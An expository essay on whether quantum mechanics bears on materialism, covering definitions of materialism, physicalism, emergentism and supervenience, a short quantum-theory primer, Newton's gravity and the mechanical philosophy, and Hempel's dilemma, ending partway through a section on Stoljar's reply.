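# Quantum Mechanics and Materialism: What Materialism, Physicalism and Emergentism Commit a Philosopher To

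## What materialism, spiritualism, mechanism, physicalism and emergentism assert

Materialism is the view that everything, minds included, is matter or depends wholly on matter. Quantum mechanics is the theory physicists use to calculate the behaviour of atoms, light and anything made of atoms. It took its present form in the years after 1925, and people have said ever since that it refutes materialism. Werner Heisenberg, one of the theory's founders, held that modern physics supports Plato against Democritus, the ancient Greek atomist. Others reply that a theory of matter cannot refute the view that everything is matter, because whatever physicists discover will be another fact about matter.

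People who disagree about whether quantum mechanics refutes materialism are mostly talking about different claims. Heisenberg took materialism to be the view that the world consists of small solid particles, each in its own place. Philosophers who call themselves materialists today usually mean that the physical facts settle all the facts about minds. The first claim could be false and the second true, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what "materialism" asserts. They also need to specify an interpretation of quantum mechanics, since physicists agree on what the theory predicts but disagree on what the world must be like for the predictions to come true.

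### Materialism and mechanism

The word "materialism" appeared in English towards the end of the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), but the doctrine is far older. Later writers report that Democritus taught that only atoms and the void exist. Thomas Hobbes and Pierre Gassendi revived a view of this kind in the seventeenth century, and in the eighteenth the French physician Julien de La Mettrie wrote its most famous work, *Man a Machine* (1747). La Mettrie can represent the classical materialist, who holds that a human being is a complicated piece of matter and that no soul steers it.

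George Berkeley, who denied that matter exists, described his opponents' notion of it as "an inert, senseless substance, in which extension, figure, and motion do actually subsist". Few materialists would accept that description now, but their core claim does not depend on it. Materialists assert that there are no minds over and above matter and what matter produces. They need not believe that matter consists of particles, or that its laws leave nothing to chance. Epicurus was clearly a materialist, yet he held that atoms swerve slightly from their paths, and on a common reading the swerve has no cause. Materialists also need not accept Karl Marx's dialectical materialism, which he and his followers developed against a materialist background.

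Mechanism began as a seventeenth-century programme to explain everything that bodies do by the size, shape, motion and contact of their parts. René Descartes followed this programme as strictly as anyone, but he also believed that the human mind is an immaterial substance. A philosopher can therefore be a thorough mechanist about bodies without being a materialist.

The word later drifted. By the twentieth century it stood for particles in motion under exact laws, and the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, set out the ideal in four conditions:

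- There is one kind of stuff, whose parts differ only in position and motion.
- There is one fundamental kind of change, change of position.
- There is one elementary law, by which particles influence each other in pairs.
- There is one simple rule for compounding these pairwise influences into the behaviour of any collection of particles.

Broad's nearest example of what he called Pure Mechanism was a set of particles attracting one another across empty space, without contact, under Newton's law of gravitation. The force between each pair follows the inverse-square law, and the total force on a particle is the vector sum of the forces from all the others. Broad also saw that the physics of his own day did not fit Pure Mechanism, because it needed two sorts of particle, protons and electrons, and its electromagnetic laws did not reduce to forces along the line between two particles. Physicists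 had therefore departed from Pure Mechanism before quantum mechanics was finished.

The mechanist picture that people contrast with quantum theory usually combines determinism with particles that always have definite positions. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its classic statement in 1814, when he wrote that an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle at one moment could calculate the whole future and the whole past. The claim that minds depend on matter implies neither determinism nor definite positions.

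### Spiritualism, dualism and idealism

Spiritualism, in philosophy, is the view that immaterial minds or spirits exist and that matter does not produce them. Victor Cousin declared in a preface of 1853 to *Lectures on the True, the Beautiful and the Good* that "our true flag is spiritualism". He traced the doctrine from Socrates and Plato through the Gospel to Descartes, and warned the young against a philosophy that preached "materialism and atheism". His spiritualism included the spirituality of the soul, the freedom and responsibility of human action, moral duty and a providential God, and he also recommended constitutional monarchy. Physics bears on very little of this, though it might bear on whether an immaterial soul can move a body, and perhaps on whether human action is free. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) follows the French tradition from Pierre Maine de Biran,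 at the start of the nineteenth century, through Félix Ravaisson to Henri Bergson, who all opposed the materialism of their day.

These philosophers' spiritualism does not depend on séances, but in English it shares its name with the movement whose members hold them and receive messages from the dead, and the two are still confused. Allan Kardec, who led the French version of the movement, tried to prevent this. In the introduction to *The Spirits' Book*, his manual of the doctrine, he wrote that "Spiritualism is the opposite of Materialism" and that anyone who believes there is more in him than matter is a spiritualist, whether or not he believes in communication with spirits. Kardec proposed the word "spiritism" for that further belief. He was right to distinguish the two, whether or not the messages are real.

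Spiritualism overlaps with dualism and idealism. Dualism holds that mental things or mental properties are distinct from physical ones. A substance dualist such as Descartes believes in immaterial minds as well as bodies. A property dualist believes that all things are physical, but that some, such as human beings, have mental properties wholly distinct from their physical properties. Idealism holds that reality is fundamentally mental. Berkeley believed that only minds and their perceptions exist, and that a table is a pattern in those perceptions. Descartes and Berkeley both count as spiritualists in the wide sense, although they disagree about whether tables are anything besides perceptions. A property dualist does not count as one, because she does not believe in immaterial minds.

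### Physicalism

Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced the word "physicalism" into philosophy in 1931 and 1932. Both belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who held that traditional metaphysics was nonsense, so physicalism could hardly be a metaphysical doctrine for them. Philosophers commonly ascribe to them a thesis about language, that every meaningful statement is equivalent in meaning to some statement in physical terms. For example, a sentence about someone's toothache would translate into sentences about bodies and behaviour.

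Hardly anyone now defends the translation thesis. The theory of meaning behind it fell out of favour after the 1930s, and "physicalism" came to name the metaphysical claim it had been meant to replace. Physicalism today is the view that everything is physical, or that the physical facts determine everything. The American philosopher David Lewis is its representative figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many writers now use "materialism" and "physicalism" interchangeably, and some prefer "physicalism" because physicists study things, such as forces, that are hardly matter in Berkeley's sense.

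The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (1998), in *Quantum Curiosities of Psychophysics*, distinguishes materialism from physicalism, which he treats as the stronger claim. His materialist holds that every empirical subject, including the mind, falls within the natural sciences taken together, while his physicalist holds that every such subject falls within physics. He connects materialism with the success of the natural sciences since about 1800, and physicalism with the success of physics since about 1900. If chemistry or biology has laws of its own that physics does not supply, Butterfield's physicalism is false, but his materialism is unaffected.

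A physicalist accepts that there are pains, parliaments and works of art. She does not claim that a physicist could explain them, or that a physical explanation would be the best one. She need not picture the physical world as billiard balls in a void, a picture that Butterfield blames for some bad arguments for physicalism. It is harder to say what she should mean by "physical", since today's physics is incomplete and nobody knows what a finished physics will contain.

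### Emergentism

The English writer George Henry Lewes first used "emergence" as a philosophical term in 1875, though John Stuart Mill had held a similar view of living things in 1843. Emergentism flourished in Britain in the 1920s. Its best-known advocates were Samuel Alexander, C. Lloyd Morgan and Broad. In his Gifford Lectures, Lloyd Morgan stressed the "incoming of the new" in evolution, such as life, mind and reflective thought.

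In Broad's exact version of emergentism, a whole consists of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. Every whole with such parts so arranged has certain characteristic properties, and the same parts can also occur in other arrangements. The emergentist adds that nobody could deduce those properties, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes. By contrast, someone who had never seen a clock, but knew about springs, wheels and the general laws of mechanics, could work out from the plan how it would run. Given what chemists knew in 1925, Broad thought the properties of chemical compounds might well not be deducible in this way.

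Emergentism, though easily mistaken for spiritualism, holds that a living body contains only matter. The biologist Hans Driesch, by contrast, explained life by an "entelechy", a non-material ingredient that living bodies contain and corpses lack. Emergentists attribute the novelty of living things to a law that applies only to matter arranged as it is in living bodies. They agree with mechanists that the parts and their arrangement completely determine the whole, in the sense that wherever the arrangement recurs, so do the properties. But mechanists hold that this connection follows from more general laws, whereas emergentists hold that it is a basic law of nature.

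Contemporary philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains. Weak emergentists are physicalists who hold that organisms and minds have real patterns and laws of their own, although the physical facts still fix everything. Strong emergentists hold that some complex wholes have fundamentally new powers that act back on the particles inside them. If they are right, the particles in a brain sometimes move differently than they would under the laws of particles alone. Strong emergentists therefore reject causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause or a fixed chance has a sufficient physical cause or a chance fixed by physical facts. Closure is defined in terms of chance as well as cause to allow for quantum events. A radium atom that decays at noon may have had no sufficient cause to decay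 then, but the decay is consistent with closure if the atom's physical state fixed its chance of decaying. From here on, "emergentism" without an adjective means the strong kind.

### Supervenience: no difference without a physical difference

Physicalists say that the physical facts "fix" all the others. Lewis explained this with a dot-matrix picture, which a printer makes by placing or not placing a dot at each point of a grid. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing in at least one dot. Lewis's term for this is supervenience. In general, A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Physicalists hold that minds, organisms and economies supervene on the physical facts, as symmetry does on the dots.

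The modern formula applies this to the whole world. If physicalism is true of our world, any possible world that is a physical duplicate of ours is a duplicate in every respect. Physicalism is therefore false if a universe could match ours particle for particle throughout its history but contain a Parisian without the toothache his counterpart here has.

Butterfield explains why a comparison of people's physical and mental properties has to include possible worlds as well as the actual one. Probably no two actual people have ever matched exactly in their physical properties. If so, "any two actual people who match physically also match mentally" is trivially true, because there is no pair to test it on. The comparison also has to cover whole worlds, because what a person thinks about depends partly on her surroundings. Nobody could have beliefs about London, for example, without some suitable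 connection to it.

The claim that every physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in every respect is too strong as a statement of physicalism. If a world could match ours physically and also contain a ghost that never affects anything, the claim would be false, yet a merely possible ghost should not make physicalism false in our world. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson therefore restricted the claim to minimal physical duplicates, worlds that contain the physical features of ours and nothing beyond what those features require.

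One set of properties can supervene on another without being definable in terms of it. Most people would agree that whether a painting is well composed depends on the paint at each square millimetre, but nobody knows how to define "well composed" in terms of paint. Butterfield keeps the word "reduction" for cases where a finite definition exists. He adds that failure to find a definition is poor evidence that none exists, because it might be a million million pages long. Whether or not a finite definition exists, a physicalist can accept that psychologists will never translate their subject into physics.

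Most philosophers now think that accepting the formula is not enough to make someone a physicalist. A necessitation dualist holds that mental facts are distinct from physical facts, but that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones in every possible world. If she is right, every physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in every respect, so her view satisfies the formula even though she is a dualist. The philosopher Kit Fine made the underlying point with Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. The set exists in exactly the worlds where Socrates does, but a set is not the same sort of thing as a man.

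One can resist by appealing to David Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If Hume was right, the necessitation dualist's position makes no sense and the gap closes. But the principle is disputed, and philosophers have more often conceded the point and looked for a stronger relation than supervenience. One candidate is grounding, on which the mental facts must hold in virtue of the physical ones, but philosophers have not agreed on which relation to use.

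The formula is weaker still if it covers only worlds that obey our laws of nature. Even an ordinary dualist can then accept it if she believes that strict laws connect brain states with experiences. Butterfield prefers this restricted version because it makes physicalism a claim that could have been false, but he admits that it counts some people as physicalists who are not physicalists in any ordinary sense. Broad is one of them. He thought that the same parts in the same arrangement always yield the same whole because of a special law of nature, so in a world without that law they might yield something else. Some philosophers think the clearest difference between strong emergentists and physicalists is that emergentists accept supervenience only under the actual laws, while physicalists accept it without that restriction.

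Before supervenience became the standard formulation, physicalists mostly stated their view as an identity claim, which has a weaker and a stronger form. Token identity is the claim that every particular thing or event is physical, so that a particular toothache is a particular event in someone's brain. Type identity is the claim that every property is a physical property, so that being in pain just is being in a certain kind of brain state. Token identity is not sufficient for physicalism, because a property dualist can accept it, since she thinks that the things with mental properties are all physical things. It is not necessary either. The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit is presumably not identical with any physical object, and physicalism might still be true.

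Type identity guarantees physicalism, but it is a much riskier claim. If an animal with a very different nervous system can feel pain, then pain is not one kind of brain state, and type identity is false, but supervenience can still be true. Many arguments about the mind are directed against type identity, but to refute physicalism they would have to refute something it requires, such as supervenience. It therefore matters little to critics that supervenience alone does not guarantee physicalism.

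### Who asserts what

The views differ over several separate claims. One is that there are no immaterial minds. Another, mind-independence, is that the world exists and has its features whether or not anyone observes it. Two more are causal closure and supervenience on the physical without restriction to the actual laws, both as defined above. At various times, mechanists have also claimed that things act only by contact, that determinism is true, and that particles have definite places. The table gives each view's usual position.

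| View | No immaterial minds | Mind-independence | Supervenience on the physical | Causal closure | Mechanist extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | asserts | asserts, at least for the existence of matter | asserts | usually asserts | leaves open |
| Physicalism | asserts | asserts, at least for the existence of the physical | asserts | asserts | leaves open |
| Mechanism | leaves open | asserts for bodies | leaves open | leaves open | asserts, in varying mixtures |
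| Emergentism (strong) | asserts | asserts | denies; accepts it under the actual laws | denies | leaves open |
| Spiritualism | denies | leaves open | denies | usually denies | leaves open |
| Dualism | substance dualists deny | usually asserts | usually denies | divided | leaves open |
| Idealism | usually denies | denies for bodies | denies | leaves open | leaves open |

A materialist who thinks that matter produced minds must hold that matter existed before minds, so its existence cannot depend on anyone observing it. It does not follow that every feature of matter, such as the exact position of an electron, has a value when nothing is measuring it. To a materialist, measuring instruments and the physicists who read them are also matter. She could accept that some features of electrons arise only when electrons interact with instruments, and still deny that minds play any special part.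 Many materialists would dislike this idea, but their materialism alone does not rule it out.

People who call themselves materialists disagree about causal closure. In modern usage "materialism" means physicalism, which requires closure. Strong emergentists reject closure but believe that only material things exist, so they are materialists in an older, looser sense. Anyone who argues that materialism is false because brains have powers their atoms lack is therefore arguing against physicalism, and is agreeing with the strong emergentists.

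Public arguments about quantum mechanics most often go wrong on the points in the last column. Materialism does not entail any of the three extra claims, though many materialists have believed some or all of them. La Mettrie, for example, was both a materialist and a mechanist, but his materialism did not commit him to mechanism.

### Quantum theory for a stranger

Send a silver atom between the poles of a suitably shaped magnet, as Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach did in 1922, and it will veer up or down by a fixed amount, never by anything in between. Physicists attribute this to a property of the atom that they call spin. Write "up" for the state of an atom that is certain to go up, and "down" for the state of one that is certain to go down. The general quantum state of the atom's spin is then

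ψ = a·up + b·down

where a and b are numbers (complex ones, in general) with |a|² + |b|² = 1. The quantum state, or wave function, is the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. If neither a nor b is zero, the state is a superposition of up and down. Max Born supplied the probability rule in 1926: the chance that the atom goes up is |a|², and the chance that it goes down is |b|².

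A superposition is different from an unsorted mixture of up atoms and down atoms. If a and b both equal 1/√2, an upright magnet sends half the atoms in the superposition up, as it would with an even mixture. A magnet turned on its side sends atoms left or right instead. The mathematics of spin identifies this particular superposition with the state "certain to go right", so every atom in it goes right, while only half the atoms in the mixture do.

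While nobody is measuring the atom, its state changes according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

in which ħ is a constant of nature, i is the square root of −1, and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy. Two features of the equation cause most of the trouble. It is deterministic: the state now, together with H, fixes the state at every later time. It is also linear, which means that if "up" would evolve into some state X and "down" into some state Y, then a·up + b·down evolves into a·X + b·Y. Superpositions never go away by themselves.

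Yet a measurement gives one result. Textbooks therefore add the collapse rule, under which a measurement that shows "up" makes the state jump from a·up + b·down to "up", and an immediate second measurement will show "up" again. The jump is sudden and random, and it violates the Schrödinger equation. Textbooks do not define "measurement", and the measurement problem is the difficulty of saying when the state stops following the equation and jumps.

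The remaining term is entanglement. Two atoms can be in the joint state

(up·down − down·up)/√2

where the first word in each pair concerns atom one and the second concerns atom two. Try to write this as one state for each atom, a·up + b·down for the first and c·up + d·down for the second. Multiplying out gives four terms, with the coefficients ac for up·up, ad for up·down, bc for down·up and bd for down·down. The joint state has no up·up term, so a or c must be zero. But if a is zero the up·down term vanishes, and if c is zero the down·up term vanishes, and the joint state contains both. No such pair of separate states exists. A joint state with this property is entangled.

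Lewis's image of dots fits an entangled pair poorly, because the pair has a joint state that cannot be described by listing a separate state for each atom. But supervenience on the physical does not require physical facts to divide into separate facts about each part. The joint state is a physical fact, so any world that duplicates ours physically also duplicates its entangled states.

Physicists use these rules to predict the results of experiments. An interpretation of quantum theory is an account of what the world is like if those predictions are right. Some interpretations keep the rules as they are, while others change them by altering the Schrödinger equation or adding particles with definite positions.

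A theory contradicts a view only if it entails the denial of something the view asserts. Suppose that the collapse rule is a basic law and the quantum state is the whole truth about an atom. Then two atoms can be exactly alike before a measurement, and one goes up while the other goes down, so determinism is false. Physicalism is not refuted, because the physicalist's formula compares worlds that match physically through their entire histories, results included, and doesn't require the past to fix the future. Causal closure also survives, since the atom's physical state fixed the chances. Even the case against determinism depends on the two suppositions. One interpretation, which adds definite particle positions to the quantum state, is deterministic and makes the same predictions, so experiments alone do not settle whether determinism is true. Someone who says that quantum mechanics refutes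 a philosophical view has usually relied on an interpretation as well as the rules, and a defender of the view can ask what rejecting that interpretation would involve.

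## Newton's gravity and the problem of defining matter by physics

Many materialists before Isaac Newton, both ancient and modern, believed that matter acts only by touching other matter. His *Principia* contradicted them in 1687, more than two centuries before quantum mechanics, by claiming that every body attracts every other body, however much empty space lies between them. If Newton's theory was right, their version of materialism was false, and materialists have had to decide ever since what they mean by "matter".

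### The mechanical philosophy and why gravity broke it

The mechanical philosophers of the seventeenth century held that a body can change another body's motion only by touching it. René Descartes explained magnets by supposing that tiny screw-shaped particles stream through a magnet and through any iron nearby, whose pores have a matching thread, and so drive the two together. He explained weight by a fast, fine matter that whirls round the Earth and forces slower bodies downwards, and he thought a larger whirlpool carried the planets round the sun. The chemist Robert Boyle explained the springiness of air by comparing its particles to a heap of wool, which springs back after a hand presses it. Thomas Hobbes applied the rule to minds as well. He thought that when someone sees a candle, pressure passes inwards from the eye, and the seeing is itself a motion inside the body. Of the three,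 only Hobbes was a materialist, because Descartes and Boyle believed in immaterial souls.

Many of these explanations look far-fetched now, but anybody could follow them. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2009), in *The Mysteries of Nature*, says that Galileo set the standard that understanding a thing meant having a mechanical model of it, a device that a craftsman could build. Galileo rejected the traditional theories of the tides because nobody could reproduce them with such a device. The mechanists' opponents were the scholastic philosophers, who had explained attraction and repulsion by "sympathies" and "antipathies" between things. Molière mocked this style of explanation in 1673 with a medical student who says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

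Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Nothing in the formula refers to anything in between. The sun holds the Earth in its orbit from about 150 million kilometres away, and as far as Newton could tell, the space between them is very nearly empty.

In an essay added to the end of the *Principia* in 1713, Newton gave reasons to doubt that gravity comes from invisible matter pushing on bodies, an explanation mechanists could still hope for. Comets cross the solar system at all angles, with no sign that Descartes's whirlpools deflect them. The push on a body should also depend on its surface area, whereas its weight depends on how much matter it contains. Doubling the width of a stone ball makes its surface area four times as large but its weight eight times as great.

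The Swiss physicist Georges-Louis Le Sage answered the point about surfaces by imagining a rain of particles flying in every direction, so small that they enter the pores of ordinary bodies and strike the parts inside. Two bodies shield each other from some of the rain, and the rain on their far sides pushes them together. The shielding weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. But the same rain should slow the planets down, and in the 1870s James Clerk Maxwell objected that so many collisions would make ordinary matter white-hot.

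Albert Einstein's theory of 1915 removed action at a distance from gravity. In his theory, a mass alters the spacetime around it, and changes in its effect spread outwards no faster than light. This did not restore the mechanical philosophy, since spacetime is nothing like the material mechanisms that philosophy relied on. Whether quantum theory brings action at a distance back is disputed, and Bell tests are the main evidence.

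### Newton's disclaimer and Leibniz's charge

Newton disliked action at a distance. In 1692 the clergyman Richard Bentley gave a series of sermons against atheism, funded by Boyle's will, and asked Newton for help with the physics. In January 1693 Newton asked Bentley not to attribute to him the idea that gravity is "essential & inherent to matter", because he did not pretend to know its cause. A month later he wrote, in a letter that The Newton Project has transcribed, that it was "unconceivable that inanimate brute matter" should affect other matter without contact, unless something immaterial acted between them. He thought the idea so absurd that no competent philosopher could believe it. He wrote that some agent following constant laws must cause gravity, but left his readers to consider whether it was material or immaterial.

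In a letter in The Newton Project's collection, Bentley argued that gravity could not belong to matter by nature. Atheists held that matter had always existed. If it had also always gravitated, he reasoned, it would have had an eternity to clump together, and the solar system would have formed before whatever date they gave for its origin. From there he could easily argue for God. So within six years of the *Principia*, a preacher was using the latest physics to argue against materialism.

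Newton's rivals on the Continent concluded instead that the theory was bad. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens called the principle of attraction an absurdity. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accused Newton of bringing back the occult qualities of the scholastics, hidden powers cited as explanations by people who could not say how they worked, like the power in the opium. Newton answered that his principles were not occult and that "their causes only are occult". Leibniz was right that nobody had explained how gravity works, and Newton agreed. But unlike the explanation given by Molière's student, Newton's theory could be used to make calculations, including the orbits of the planets.

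Physicists gradually sided with Newton. Chomsky cites the historian Thomas Kuhn's estimate that Newton's physics took forty years to replace Descartes's, even in British universities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* describes physics as largely Newtonian throughout the eighteenth century and much of the nineteenth.

Some historians go further and credit Newton with refuting materialism. Alexandre Koyré, whom Chomsky quotes with approval, held that Newton had shown a purely materialistic pattern of nature to be impossible. This follows only if a materialist must believe, as Hobbes did, that bodies act solely by contact. Gravity is evidence for a mind that can exist without matter only if one already accepts Bentley's guess about what causes gravity.

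### Newtonian mechanism after Laplace

People often say that quantum mechanics overthrew "Newtonian mechanism", by which they usually mean the physics of Pierre-Simon Laplace and his followers around 1800. The name is misleading, because Newton's own theory overthrew mechanism in the original sense. The Laplacians took forces across empty space for granted and tried to explain capillary action, light and heat by forces between particles. Laplace was also a determinist.

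By 1925 the meaning of "mechanism" had reversed. Broad's closest example of Pure Mechanism was attraction under Newton's law, which a mechanist of 1687 would have cited as the best reason to think mechanism false.

If quantum mechanics overthrew a mechanistic view of the world, it was Laplace's rather than Newton's. Newton expected the planets' pulls on one another to disorder the solar system gradually, until God had to put it right. Laplace later calculated that the most worrying of these irregularities, in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn, reverses itself over about nine centuries.

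### What the materialists did next

Eighteenth-century materialists abandoned the mechanists' account of matter but still denied that there are immaterial souls. Julien de La Mettrie still described man as a machine, but one whose parts have powers that no clock spring has. In 1747 he pointed out that a frog's heart keeps beating after it is cut out, and he concluded that living tissue can move itself. He admitted that he did not know what matter or motion is. He found it no harder to suppose that organised matter thinks than that matter can be electrical.

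Baron d'Holbach published his *System of Nature* in 1770 under a dead man's name. He recognised only matter and motion, but he made motion essential to matter, whereas Descartes had needed God to set matter moving. D'Holbach was also a thorough determinist. He wrote, forty-four years before Laplace described an all-knowing intellect, that no grain of dust in a whirlwind lies where it does by chance, and that a geometer who knew all the forces at work could demonstrate why each grain moves as it does.

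Joseph Priestley, a chemist and Christian minister, changed the account of matter most. He took a hint from John Locke, who wrote that, for all anyone knew, God could give suitably arranged matter the power to think. Locke had been impressed by gravity, which matter produced in a way he could not conceive. The usual argument for an immaterial soul was that matter is solid and inert, and nothing solid and inert could think, so something else in us does the thinking. In *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777), Priestley replied that since Newton, physicists had explained more and more by powers of attraction and repulsion and hardly anything by solidity, so perhaps nothing in nature is solid. If matter consists of powers, it no longer seems incapable of thought. He later wrote that we have just as much reason to conclude that "the brain thinks, as that it is white, and soft".

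Priestley's point about solidity only removes an objection to materialism. Matter may be compatible with thought even if something other than matter does the thinking. To argue that matter does think, Priestley needed ordinary evidence that people's thinking depends on the state of their brains, and he appealed to it. His materialism therefore rested on facts about brains, and he could be vague about what brains are made of.

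### Chomsky's argument

If materialists can change their account of matter whenever physicists do, it is unclear what they believe. Chomsky argues that materialism has had no definite content since Newton.

Chomsky thinks that Descartes, by contrast, had a real problem. Descartes had a clear notion of body as extended stuff that acts by contact. He noticed that people use language in ways that suit their situation without being compelled by it. He could not see how parts pushing on one another would produce this, so he posited a second substance, much as a physicist posits a new particle. Then Newton showed that contact could not explain even the fall of a stone. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher, mocked Descartes's soul as a ghost in a machine, and Chomsky replies that Newton exorcised the machine and left the ghost intact. In Chomsky's view, nobody has replaced the clear notion of body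 that Newton's work destroyed, and "physical" now means only whatever scientists understand fairly well at the time.

The mind-body problem is supposed to be whether the mind is something over and above the body. Chomsky, as quoted by Edward Feser (2010), holds that without "a definite conception of body" we cannot even ask whether some phenomena fall outside it. He proposes studying the mind as chemists studied chemical bonds, by finding principles that work and hoping that someone will later connect them with the rest of science. If he is right, quantum mechanics did not refute materialism, because there had been nothing to refute since Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687. James Hill (2014), in *Noam Chomsky's Critique of Materialism*, notes that this early date sets Chomsky apart from people who are moved by the exotic content of quantum theory.

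One can reply that the mind-body problem does not need a definition of body. We can ask whether all the other facts about a person with a toothache and her surroundings fix how it feels, without saying what "physical" means. Daniel Stoljar's *Hempel's Dilemma* makes the point with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room and seems to learn something new when she first sees red. Anyone persuaded by this ought to conclude that facts about experience do not follow from facts of any other kind, whether or not those other facts count as physical.

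Hill makes a similar objection to Chomsky. Chomsky puts the mental on a par with the chemical, the optical and the electrical, but people know their own pains from the inside, which is not how anyone knows a chemical reaction. This difference seems enough to raise the mind-body question. Chomsky mentions in passing that someone might argue this way.

The reply preserves the mind-body problem but does not save physicalism, or at least does not explain what a physicalist is asserting. A physicalist claims that everything is physical, so she must say what "physical" means.

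### Hempel's dilemma

The obvious account is that physicists decide. Whatever they find in their investigations is physical. Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, asked which physicists this meant. Eighteenth-century physicists believed in caloric, a fluid that they identified with heat, and there is no such thing. Today's physicists will surely revise their theories too. Hempel was criticising the Vienna Circle's translation thesis, but philosophers soon turned his question against the claim that everything is physical. Stoljar sets out the argument like this:

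- If physical properties are by definition the properties in current physical theory, then physicalism is false.
- If physical properties are by definition the properties in an ideal, final physical theory, then we do not know what physicalism asserts.
- One of these definitions must be correct.
- Therefore either physicalism is false or we do not know what it asserts.

The discovery of electron spin shows why someone might accept the first premise. Suppose a philosopher in 1900 defines "physical" by the physics of the day, with its masses, charges and electromagnetic fields. In 1925 physicists introduce electron spin to explain, among other things, how silver atoms behave in a magnet. Spin is not on her list and does not follow from anything on it, so by her definition physicalism is false. Nobody sensible would conclude that spin refutes physicalism, but a philosopher who defines "physical"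 by today's physics runs the same risk. Jessica Wilson (2005), in *On Characterizing the Physical*, adds that the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, is inconsistent with Einstein's theory of gravity. Current physics as a whole is therefore, strictly speaking, already false.

The second premise concerns a completed physics, which nobody has yet. Stoljar imagines that physicists finish their work in 3027 with a theory of three properties, F, G and H. A physicalist who relies on that theory today believes, without knowing what F, G and H are, that they fix everything else, and it is hard to have reasons for or against such a claim. Worse, one of the three properties might be mental. If the physicists of 3027 need irreducible thoughts in their basic laws, thoughts will count as physical, and someone who believes in souls could call himself a physicalist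 without changing his mind.

Hempel's dilemma may be a problem for dualists as well as physicalists. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *Hempel's Dilemma: Not Only for Physicalism*, argue that it applies equally to any changeable theory of the deep structure behind our experience, including a dualist's. David Buzaglo (2024), in *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma*, disagrees. He accepts that everyone faces the general sceptical worry that past theories have failed and ours may too. But he thinks a second worry, about the particular puzzles of current physics, is a problem for physicalists and not for dualists. The second worry is more interesting here because the measurement problem is one of the best-known puzzles in current physics.

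### Whether quantum theory can contradict physicalism on either definition

Suppose that "physical" means what belongs to current physics. Quantum theory is part of current physics, so superpositions, entangled states and irreducible chances are physical by definition. Physicalism is probably false on this definition, because current physics is incomplete. It would be false even if the only thing missing were a new particle with no bearing on the mind.

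If "physical" means whatever the final physics will include, then any part of quantum theory that survives will be physical. So will a mind that collapses wave functions, if the final theory includes one. Lenin defined matter as the objective reality that exists outside our minds. New discoveries in physics would not refute this definition either, since any particle or field would count as matter.

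Physicalism still has some content on the final-physics definition. Wilson points out that physics deals with the most fundamental things, which leaves open whether everything else depends on them. If F, G and H don't determine whether anyone is in pain, physicalism is false. But that would be a discovery about pain, and it need not involve quantum theory.

Anyone who wants to refute physicalism with quantum theory needs a definition of "physical" that excludes something in advance, and so does a physicalist who wants her view to be worth holding. Only some of the replies to Hempel provide one. The best way to test them is to ask what would follow if fundamental physics included minds.

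### Staying with current physics

Andrew Melnyk, whose argument Wilson examines, admits that physicalism based on current physics is very likely false, but denies that this is a reason to abandon it. He thinks scientists favour a hypothesis when they find it more probable than its relevant rivals, which are the hypotheses that someone has actually formulated to explain the same things. "Physicalism is false" is not a relevant rival because it explains nothing. A physicalist might therefore give her view a probability of 5 per cent and dualism 1 per cent, and still reasonably remain a physicalist.

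Wilson objects that two theories that contradict each other cannot both be true. The Standard Model and Einstein's theory contradict each other, so a hypothesis that includes both has a probability of zero, rather than more than 1 per cent. She thinks scientists actually believe that current physics is on the right track. A physicalist could say the same, but would then have to explain what it means for a false theory to be close to the truth, and Wilson suspects that the explanation would refer to the final theory after all.

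If physicists discovered fundamental minds, Melnyk's physicalism would be false, and he could adopt a better-supported rival. That seems right. Strictly, though, any new fundamental property would also make his physicalism false, and most physicalists would not expect a new kind of charge to count against their view.

Peter Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, defends current physics on different grounds. He argues that physicists know fairly well where their theories can be trusted, and that mental processes fall well within that domain. Future discoveries about black holes or the first moments of the universe will not change the physics that applies to brains. This is a good answer to the worry that past theories have failed, but a weaker one to the measurement problem, which arises in ordinary laboratories at ordinary energies.

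Alyssa Ney also stays with current physics, but she thinks physicalism is an attitude, not a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her physicalist resolves to form her view of what exists "completely and solely according to what physics says exists". A resolution is neither true nor false, so no experiment could refute it. Ney considers a case in which physicists in the year 3000 have to include irreducible mental entities in their theory. Someone who kept the resolution would then believe in irreducible minds, and it would be very strange to call her a physicalist. Ney replies that the physicalist's attitude might still differ from the dualist's even when they hold the same beliefs. Even if it does, describing someone's attitude does not answer the question of whether the world is wholly physical.

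### Resemblance to familiar things

Stoljar thinks the mistake in Hempel's dilemma is the premise that "physical" must be defined by either current physics or the final physics. His counterexample is impetus, a power that medieval physicists believed a thrower gives to a stone, which keeps it moving until its weight and the air wear the power out. No stone has impetus, so neither current physics nor the final physics will include it. Yet it is surely a physical property. If medieval physics were true and the world contained only what it describes, everything would be physical. Physical properties must therefore be those that belong to a certain kind of theory, whether or not the theory is true.

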